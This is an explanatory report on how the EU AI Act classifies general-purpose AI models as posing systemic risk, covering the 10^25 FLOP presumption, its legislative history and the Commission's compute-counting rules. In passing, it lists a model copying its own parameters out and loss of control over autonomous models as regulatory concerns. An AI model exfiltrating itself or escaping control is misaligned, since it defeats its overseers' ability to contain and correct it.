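# Notification, designation and rebuttal of systemic risk for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

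## General-purpose AI models, systemic risk and the rules that follow

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished tools such as a chatbot or a program that helps run border control, and their strictness depends on what the system is for. Chapter V instead concerns the large models underneath many of those tools, and its rules depend on how capable the model is.

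Chapter V contains a stricter class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. A model enters this class mainly through the amount of computation used to train it. The law presumes that a model belongs if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a computer carries out). The provider must notify the authorities of such a model, but may argue at the same time that it is an exception. The authorities can also add a model to the class by their own decision.

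The European Commission, the EU's executive body, alone enforces the Act for general-purpose AI models, whereas national authorities share enforcement for most AI systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and under Article 3(47) every reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The scientific panel consists of independent experts who can alert the Commission to a model they think belongs in the stricter class. It has 60 members, according to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the Act means and can review the fines that the Commission imposes.

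### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

An AI model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Article 3(63), in the Commission's online text of *Article 3*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into a variety of downstream systems or applications, regardless of how the developer releases it. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

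The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), known here as the Guidelines, set out an indicative criterion for companies unsure whether the law covers their model. The criterion is intended to be simple to check. A model meets it if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language (as text or speech) or images or video from text.

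The 10^23 FLOP figure is a proxy for both the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it, because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) multiplied by the number of training examples. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, had already suggested that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general, and training such a model takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission consulted the public on a different figure in spring 2025 and changed it after concluding that some of its smaller reference models, which academic groups and research non-profits had built purely for research, did not represent what the Act ought to cover.

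The restriction to language, images and video is based on how broad the Commission judges a model's abilities to be. Models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings so wide a range of abilities. Image and video generators tend to be narrower, but the Commission still includes them because their output is flexible.

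A model's actual capabilities override the criterion in both directions. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion because it generates text and exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but it is not a general-purpose AI model if transcription is all it does competently. The Commission reaches the same result for a music generator that sings the lyrics it receives, even though singing lyrics is technically generating speech. A chess model trained with the same amount of compute does not meet the criterion, because it produces no relevant output. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is a general-purpose AI model if it is broadly capable.

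The figures 10^23 and 10^25 differ in legal status. The Act itself sets 10^25 and attaches legal consequences to it, while 10^23 appears only in the Guidelines, which do not bind providers. The Commission acknowledges in the Guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but says it will base its enforcement on the reading they contain. A provider that departs from the Guidelines therefore does not break the law by that fact alone, but it can expect the Commission to act on its own reading unless and until the Court disagrees. The text dates from July 2025, and the Commission formally adopted it that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento.

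### Providers and the market

The duties fall on the provider. Under Article 3(3), this is the person or body that markets a general-purpose AI model under its own name or trademark, having either built the model or commissioned someone else to build it. A provider that gives its model away has the same status as one that charges for it. If a company commissions a model from a contractor and releases it under its own brand, the company is the provider, not the contractor. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider, and hosting the model does not make the repository's host a provider. Where a consortium has a model built, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment.

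Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as those based inside it when they place a model on the EU market. Before placing a model on the EU market, they must normally also appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A company can do this through an interface that lets other programs call the model (an API), a download, a cloud service, or a chatbot or phone app that contains the model. The Commission also includes a model that a company only runs internally, if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. If a developer supplies its model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a product that it then sells in the EU, the Commission treats the developer as the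 provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the Union market. In that case, the customer is the provider.

Companies also modify each other's models, and the Act does not settle when the modifier becomes the provider. Under the Commission's indicative threshold, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of further training. Ordinary fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller, specialised set of data) uses far less. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that a model modified beyond this threshold also has high-impact capabilities.

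### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Two definitions determine which models fall into the stricter class, and the second builds on the first. The first, in Article 3(64), defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative, so the most advanced models of 2024 would not meet it in a year when much better ones exist. The Commission accepts this in the Guidelines, where it treats the required level as one that will change over time.

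Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model and sell what they have built. Wide reach without any prospect of harm is not enough, because Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

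In practice, the European Commission uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk of large-scale harm. Its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. By summer 2026, its list also included cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

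Article 51 sets out two routes into the class. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The count includes the main training run, fine-tuning and some generation of synthetic data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this route the "compute threshold condition". The label is convenient but imprecise, because the legal test is capability and the amount of computation is evidence of it. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can therefore argue against its classification. A model that matched the most capable models with less computation would also meet the condition, but its capabilities would have to be shown without the presumption.

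Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first route. It bases this decision on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. This route exists because a model can matter without being at the frontier. According to the Commission's 2024 answers, less advanced models may also pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or "scaffolding", the software that surrounds a model and extends what it can do. This is slightly at odds with the definition of systemic risk, which ties it to high-impact capabilities, but the word "equivalent" in Article 51(1)(b) reconciles the two.

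Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change specified parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. A note on the Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review".

### What the stricter class changes

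Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four more for systemic-risk models:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
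- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, whether they arise from developing the model, from placing it on the market or from its use.
- **Incident reporting.** It must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure that it runs on.

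These duties apply throughout the model's life. Under the Commission's Guidelines, that life begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities, and the provider's later versions count as the same model. The Act's definition of "serious incident", written for AI systems, covers events such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission also includes serious security breaches, among them the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, or by other adequate means that they must explain and justify.

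Classification as a systemic-risk model also removes the exemptions for open-source providers. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its parameters, architecture and usage information public, is normally exempt from both documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative. Without these exemptions, it must meet the complete set of duties, not only the copyright policy and training summary required of all providers.

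Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The EUR 15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below EUR 500 million, and could exceed a small company's annual revenue. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to be heard. The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

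The maximum fine is the same for every provider of a general-purpose AI model, but classifying a model as posing systemic risk adds duties that its provider can be fined for breaching. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission note, describes technical dialogue with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal measures kept for cases where dialogue is not enough.

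### Calendar

Chapter V took effect in stages. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose AI models.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. The duties for general-purpose AI models do not apply yet. |
| 2 August 2025 | Those duties begin to apply, including the ones for systemic-risk models. The Commission can now decide which models belong in the class, but it cannot yet impose fines. |
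| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, fines among them. |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models that they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. |

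## 2021 to 2024: how a computing threshold entered the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models. The proposal sorted AI by use, so a program that screened job applicants would face strict requirements because of the decisions it influenced, whatever model it used. This approach barely covered models with no particular use. The European Commission (2023) later wrote that large general-purpose models had become prominent while the law was being negotiated, and that consumer applications that did not exist in 2019 had quickly gained a vast number of users.

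Under the EU's legislative procedure, the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament each adopt a position on a proposal, then settle their differences in meetings with the Commission called trilogues. Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, when the trilogues reached the rules on models. Much of the detail below comes from two Council of the EU notes that the Spanish Presidency wrote for the other governments, both titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) and dated 17 October and 28 November.

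### Council and Parliament start from different ends

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. It added an Article 4b, which put duties on providers of "general purpose AI systems" that others might use in high-risk applications and let the Commission adjust those duties later. The duties still depended on possible high-risk use, and the article had no test of size or capability.

Parliament proposed rules further up the supply chain, for what were then called foundation models. Article 28b of an April 2023 draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), required providers of these models to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, check their data sources, test and document each model, and register it in an EU database. These duties applied to every foundation model, regardless of size.

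The same draft contained a much weaker computing threshold than the Act has now. Parliament's negotiators defined "large training runs" as the production of powerful models with computing resources "above a very high threshold". The AI Office would set the number in guidelines, keep a record of known runs and report on them every year. Crossing the threshold would have brought a model to the authorities' attention without adding to its provider's duties.

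Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*). The first trilogue began immediately after the vote.

### October 2023: the presumption appears

One possible compromise was to put light duties on all foundation models and heavier ones on a few. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint from an AI governance non-profit, made the case for tiers in September. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally suggested a two-tier solution, according to press reports relayed in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Negotiators then needed a way to decide which models would carry the heavier duties.

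The Spanish Presidency proposed a computing threshold in its October 2023 note to identify "very capable" foundation models, which would carry extra duties. It defined these as models whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art and might not yet be fully understood. It acknowledged that no tools existed to predict or measure such capabilities, so it used a proxy that researchers had identified, the amount of computation used in training. It also acknowledged that this proxy rested on very recent calculations, made only for large language models. It wanted the threshold to match the computation used to train the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, so that the law would cover the most advanced models when it took effect. The note did not give a figure.

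Because the proxy was so uncertain, the Presidency made it a presumption. A provider whose model reached the threshold would have to notify the AI Office, and could rebut the presumption in the same notification. The Office could also, exceptionally, treat a model below the threshold as very capable, for instance after a warning from scientists. The Commission would revise the threshold as measurement improved. These provisions outlined most of what became Articles 51 and 52. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on large online platforms, had a similar design, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) counts it among the laws the negotiators drew on.

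The Presidency also proposed a separate tier for general-purpose systems "at scale", with provisional thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. A widely used system could face extra duties even if its underlying model was unremarkable.

Google opposed thresholds based on either computation or user numbers in a paper it circulated that month, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). Its main technical argument was that computation tracks capability only while architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and that in practice all three keep changing. It pointed to Mistral 7B and LLaMA, small models that performed surprisingly well, and to models trained to copy the behaviour of larger ones. It also argued that two models trained with the same number of FLOP could differ greatly in safety if only one developer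 had tested its model carefully. Google objected to user numbers because it thought a model with few users could do great damage if those users made decisions in critical sectors. If there had to be an extra tier, Google wanted performance tests to define it, and it compared these to crash tests for cars.

This proposal depended on tests that did not yet exist. Google acknowledged this and suggested leaving the benchmarks to voluntary codes. The Presidency had also recognised the gap, but concluded that the law should use computation in the meantime. The final Act included both a legal test of capability and a presumption based on computation.

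### November 2023: three governments against binding rules

By mid-November several member states, including France and Germany, opposed the tiered approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. The two governments then joined Italy in an informal position paper that rejected any statutory rules for foundation models. To avoid introducing untested norms, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. They also argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*.

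According to Agence Europe, the plan from France, Germany and Italy would have had developers publish data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. There would have been no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Such a law would not have needed a threshold, because no binding duty would have depended on one.

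The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' change of course to pressure from AI companies in their own countries. In a survey of positions dated 1 December, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) noted that the French developer Mistral AI had complained loudly about the cost of compliance. At that point, Parliament was insisting on binding requirements, the Commission and the Spanish Presidency wanted two tiers, and the Council as a whole remained divided.

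The Presidency's draft of 28 November tried to win everyone's agreement. It kept the tiers but, in the Presidency's words, contained "only very limited obligations", which providers could meet by following codes of practice. It also proposed a figure for the computing threshold, which the October note had left open. A model would count as a systemic-risk model if it had high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^26 FLOP, or a significant impact on the market because of its reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The US executive order on AI, issued the month before, also used the figure of 10^26.

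### December 2023: why 10^25

The decisive trilogue began at 3 p.m. on 6 December, and negotiators settled the rules on models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the pressure for codes of conduct. The strictest duties did become binding law, but Parliament had wanted extensive duties for every foundation model, and the deal reserved most of them for a small class. Codes remained as one way of showing compliance. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* noted reports after the first day that the agreement depended on the computing power used in training.

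The threshold was now 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the November figure. The Commission published its reasons on 11 December in a question-and-answer document, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose answer on the threshold does not mention 10^26. Its first point was that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the day, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, named the same two models in his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) and allowed for perhaps one or two others. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no existing models. The lower threshold applied to the existing generation of models, whereas the Presidency had aimed its October threshold at the next one.

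The Commission's second reason was precaution. It argued that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough, and that it was reasonable to put extra duties on their providers because the models could pose systemic risks.

In answers on general-purpose models published after the deal, the European Commission said that training a model at the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros, citing a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. At that price, a university or small company was unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. The estimate also came after the deal, so it supports the choice of threshold but cannot have prompted it.

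Computation also has a practical advantage over a capability test, because a developer can know the figure in advance. Recital 112, in Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, explains that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources upfront, so providers can tell whether they will cross the threshold before training is complete. Benchmarks can be run only once there is a model to test. Early notice matters most for models that a company plans to release openly, because the necessary safety measures may be harder to take after release.

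None of these reasons shows that a model above 10^25 FLOP is dangerous, and the Commission did not claim that they did. It called FLOP "a first proxy for model capabilities" and said the threshold could be raised or lowered as tests improved and as the computation needed for a given performance changed. A definition based only on FLOP would have been simpler, but it would have covered harmless models without letting their providers rebut the classification, and it would have missed models that reached the same capabilities with less computation.

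### From the November draft to Article 52

Lawyers and officials spent the months after the December deal turning it into legal text. Algolia's *Article 52b*, part of an unofficial searchable copy of the provisional agreement, reproduces the procedure article as it stood during that period. The final text, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), is dated 13 June 2024.

| | Draft of 28 November 2023 (Article B) | Provisional text (Article 52b) | Final Act (Article 52) |
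|---|---|---|---|
| Models the provider must notify | Those with high-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^26 FLOP) or wide reach (presumed at 10,000 business users) | Those with high-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Same as provisional text |
| Start of the two-week deadline | When the model meets the requirements | When the model meets them, or when it becomes known that it will | Same as provisional text |
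| How the Commission updates the criteria for designation | Implementing acts | Delegated acts | Delegated acts |
| Reassessment of a designated model | None | On "objective, concrete and new reasons" | On "objective, detailed and new reasons" |

The substantive changes all came before the provisional text. A model's reach no longer placed it in the systemic-risk class automatically, and the figure of 10,000 business users moved to Annex XIII, where it counts as evidence when the Commission considers designating a model. The notification deadline was set to start when a provider learns that its model will cross the threshold, which gave the authorities the early notice described in Recital 112. Providers could also ask the Commission to reassess a designation.

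The switch from implementing to delegated acts was a concession to Parliament. Member states have more say over implementing acts, and the Presidency had told them in November that it would insist on implementing acts but might have to give way in some cases. The provision on updating the threshold also changed. In November it only gave the Commission the power to update the threshold, while the final Act obliges the Commission to do so when necessary.

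Most changes to the procedure article after the provisional text were minor drafting corrections. The provisional version still referred to "points (a)" of the classification article because the drafters had deleted only "or (b)" when they removed the business-user route. It also mistakenly cited Article 74(2), the procedure for implementing acts, as the basis for the Commission's delegated acts. The final Act corrects both errors and replaces "requirements" with a single "condition". It also changes "concrete" to "detailed" in the wording on reassessment requests, which comes closest to a change of meaning, though a slight one.

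The rebuttal clause changed earlier, between October and November, from a test of capability to a test of risk. Under the October note, a provider would have had to show that its model was not "very capable". From November onwards, it had to show that the model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", presented no systemic risk. The November version remained in the final Act.

### Too high, too low or the wrong measure

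Hacker thought the threshold was too high. Lowering it to 10^24 FLOP would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which in his view already showed systemic risks, and he urged the Commission to make the change by delegated act. He also argued that fixing a fault once in the underlying model is cheaper than fixing it in a thousand products built on it, and cited a Future Society study that put the cost of compliance for 10^24 FLOP models at roughly 1% of total development costs. The Commission's general answer to such criticism was that it could adjust the threshold and designate individual models below it.

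Few people at the time seem to have argued in detail that 10^25 was too low, although the Presidency had proposed a figure ten times higher less than two weeks before the deal. Industry mostly complained about the burden of having binding rules at all. The case for a higher figure grew with time, and by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

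Others thought computation was the wrong thing to count. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) contrasted the Act's default criterion with the centre's own earlier proposal, which also had two tiers but focused on a model's demonstrated impact on the market. That would have tied the duties more closely to actual consequences. But market impact, as Google had objected about user numbers, can be known only after a model is in use, which is too late for a rule meant to give the authorities warning.

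*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper published in May 2024, defended the approach but conceded much of the criticism, describing training computation as "an imperfect proxy for risk". Some models trained with a great deal of computation may pose little danger, which is the problem the rebuttal clause addresses. The power to designate models covers the opposite case, in which a model trained with much less computation may be dangerous. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability, and the power to change the threshold addresses this if the Commission uses it.

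## 2024 to 2025: how training compute is to be counted

The Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute but gives no method for adding it up. The closest guidance is Recital 111, which includes all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. A developer could not tell from this whether to count a failed experiment, a purchased data set, or the training of a large model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one. The answers hardly matter for a model far above the threshold, but they can determine whether the presumption applies to one near it.

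### The expert pool and the consultation

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, began studying the question soon after the political agreement of December 2023. Its first internal study, with two outside experts, concluded that Chapter V needed more scientific work. From September 2024 to June 2025, the centre ran a pool of 15 external experts, working closely with the AI Office. The pool wrote six studies, which the centre announced in October 2025, three months after the Guidelines were published. The Commission already had the experts' advice by then, because they had taken part in the consultation on the draft Guidelines.

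*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a full set of counting rules. It has the same title as the May 2024 paper, and Lennart Heim co-wrote both. The four authors acknowledged that they relied heavily on limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees, because the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published details of its training. The study gives their opinion, not the Commission's, and the Commission departed from it on several points.

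The public stage began on 22 April 2025 with the AI Office's working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. Companies, researchers, civil society groups and public authorities could respond until 22 May. The Commission showed a later version to the member states on 30 June and published the final text on 18 July. The counting rules changed a good deal in those three months.

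| | Working paper, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Simplifications are acceptable if they change the result by less than 5% | The estimate must be accurate to within 30% |
| Synthetic data | Counts, with reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical | Counts unless the data is public; discarded samples count too |
| Parent models in distillation, reward models | No rule | Their training does not count |
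| Parameters in the short formula | Only those active in each pass | All parameters, but the formula covers only some dense models |
| Mixture-of-experts models | The training of the component models counts | No specific rule |

*EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, lists the error margin and the examples of excluded activities among the notable changes. The underlying test also changed. In April the AI Office decided what to count by stage of work. It included work done as part of training or to feed directly into it, and excluded research and test runs before the large pre-training run. By July the Commission's test was whether the compute had contributed to the model's capabilities.

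### What counts and what does not

Under the general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to what the model can do. The European Commission did not attempt a complete list, because training methods are so varied and change so quickly, but it gave examples on both sides. The total includes:

- all compute that directly updates the model's parameters, at any stage of training;
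- the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples that the provider throws away. If a model writes 100 answers and the provider trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the provider needed all of them to find those 10;
- the training of any existing weights (the main kind of parameter) that go into the model, whether the provider merges several models, averages them, or uses an old model as the starting point for a new one.

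The provider may leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and other tests that diagnose the model without improving it;
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data;
- the training of the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a developer trains one model, usually a small one, on the outputs of another;
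- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during later training;
- the repetition of calculations to save memory.

A provider that generates a data set and trains on a tenth of it must count the compute used to generate the whole set, including the discarded samples. If it abandons the data set as a failed experiment and uses none of it, it does not count that compute.

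This broad count applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 criterion used to identify general-purpose models, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates parameters, so the same model can have two different totals.

### Estimating from the hardware

Providers may use any method that is accurate enough, and the Commission describes two. The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

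C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which developers train most models) or other hardware units, and L is the time they run, in seconds. H is the peak theoretical performance of one unit, in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the units achieve. A provider with several types of chip uses an average for H, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

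Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 teraFLOP (989 trillion FLOP) per second and running at 50% utilisation, together perform 10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5, or about 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second. That is about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so they pass 10^25 FLOP after about 23 days and reach about 3.8 × 10^25 in 90 days. The European Commission used the same peak and utilisation figures for one of its reference models, a small language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train. The 10,000 chips would do that work in 37 hours.

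The result depends heavily on U. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. The same chips need about 58 days to pass the threshold at 20% utilisation and less than 20 days at 60%.

Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more common 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations at every precision equally. A provider that switched to 8-bit training at the same utilisation would therefore pass the threshold in under 12 days. Equal counting is defensible, because Erben and colleagues found that higher precision makes a model only marginally better for the same number of operations.

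### Estimating from the model's design

The architecture-based approach needs no information about chips. The provider multiplies the number of full passes made in training by the number of operations in each pass. A full pass consists of a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. For some large language models there is a short version:

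C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and a backward pass about 4, which add up to the 6 in the formula. Tokens count each time they are used in training. One of the Commission's reference models was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

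A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25. A 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same data uses 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 24 trillion tokens to cross it.

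The short formula leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, so the Commission restricts it to models whose parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in that text. As worded, the restriction excludes almost no models, because a text of 131,000 tokens requires far more than about 11,000 parameters and the smallest of the Commission's reference models has 600 million. Erben and colleagues give a more useful check using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which saw texts of 131,000 tokens in about 5% of its training. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They warn that the gap could become too large to ignore if developers trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

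The two approaches can agree closely. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the AI Office calculated 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP from the design and 2.1 × 10^22 from the hardware. Across 23 models, however, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They wanted providers to use an average of the two and report both figures, so that a large discrepancy would alert the regulator to a mistake or an undercount. The Commission requires only one estimate.

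### The 30% margin

The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training ends. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The 5% figure in the working paper applied only to simplifications in the calculation and did not limit the total error.

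Suppose a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, with the 30 per cent margin of error the Commission accepts. The true figure may be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the model may be above the threshold. The same is possible for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24, while a model with an estimate of up to about 1.4 × 10^25 may be below the threshold.

The margin of error does not change the threshold, because the presumption in Article 51(2) depends on the compute actually used. The presumption therefore applies to a model that used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever its provider estimated. The Commission gives no special rule for providers whose estimates are within the margin of error of the threshold, but it expects any provider with an estimate below the threshold to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use.

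Averaging the two results would not have removed the problem, because the choice of mean can also decide whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, one approach might give 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model and the other 1.19 × 10^25, which is 1.4 times as much. In the main text of their study, Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two figures), which puts this model just above the threshold, at 1.006 × 10^25. In their annex they recommend the harmonic mean, which puts it just below, at 9.9 × 10^24.

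### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Many developers now improve a model after pre-training through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make higher-rated attempts more likely. The compute used for the adjustments clearly counts. The Commission does not mention the compute used to generate the attempts, but the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and amount to private synthetic data, so on the natural reading that compute counts too, even for failed attempts.

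A model's attempts at a task can take far more compute than the parameter updates that follow. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting parameter updates alone would have missed more than 99% of the computation. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but developers of language models have begun to use similar methods.

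In April 2025 the AI Office still assumed that pre-training made up the vast majority of compute for the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues estimated that one stage of Llama 3.1 405B's later training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, they put the share of all training after pre-training at about 20%, and said they would not have expected this a year earlier. If the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model above were only 80% of its total, the total would be 7.9 × 10^24, inside the band where the margin makes the answer uncertain. If they were 60%, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

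### Distillation

The exclusion for distillation covers the training of the parent model. A company could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, keep it in-house and sell only a smaller one distilled from it, and the smaller model's total would not include those 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The exclusion does not cover running the parent. If a 400-billion-parameter parent processes all 15 trillion tokens so that the 70-billion-parameter model can learn from its predictions, the forward passes alone take 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. These passes contribute to the small model's capabilities, so they should count under the general rule, and they put the small model over the 10^25 threshold even without the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training. Erben and colleagues would also count running a fixed parent model but not training it. A provider that distils from less text can still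 stay well below 10^25.

It is less clear whether a distilled model is a separate model. A provider's later versions of a model count as the same model, and the Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends. If a distilled model were a version of its parent, it would share the parent's classification, and its compute would not need to be counted separately. The exclusion makes most sense if the Commission regards the two as distinct.

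### Mixture-of-experts and merged models

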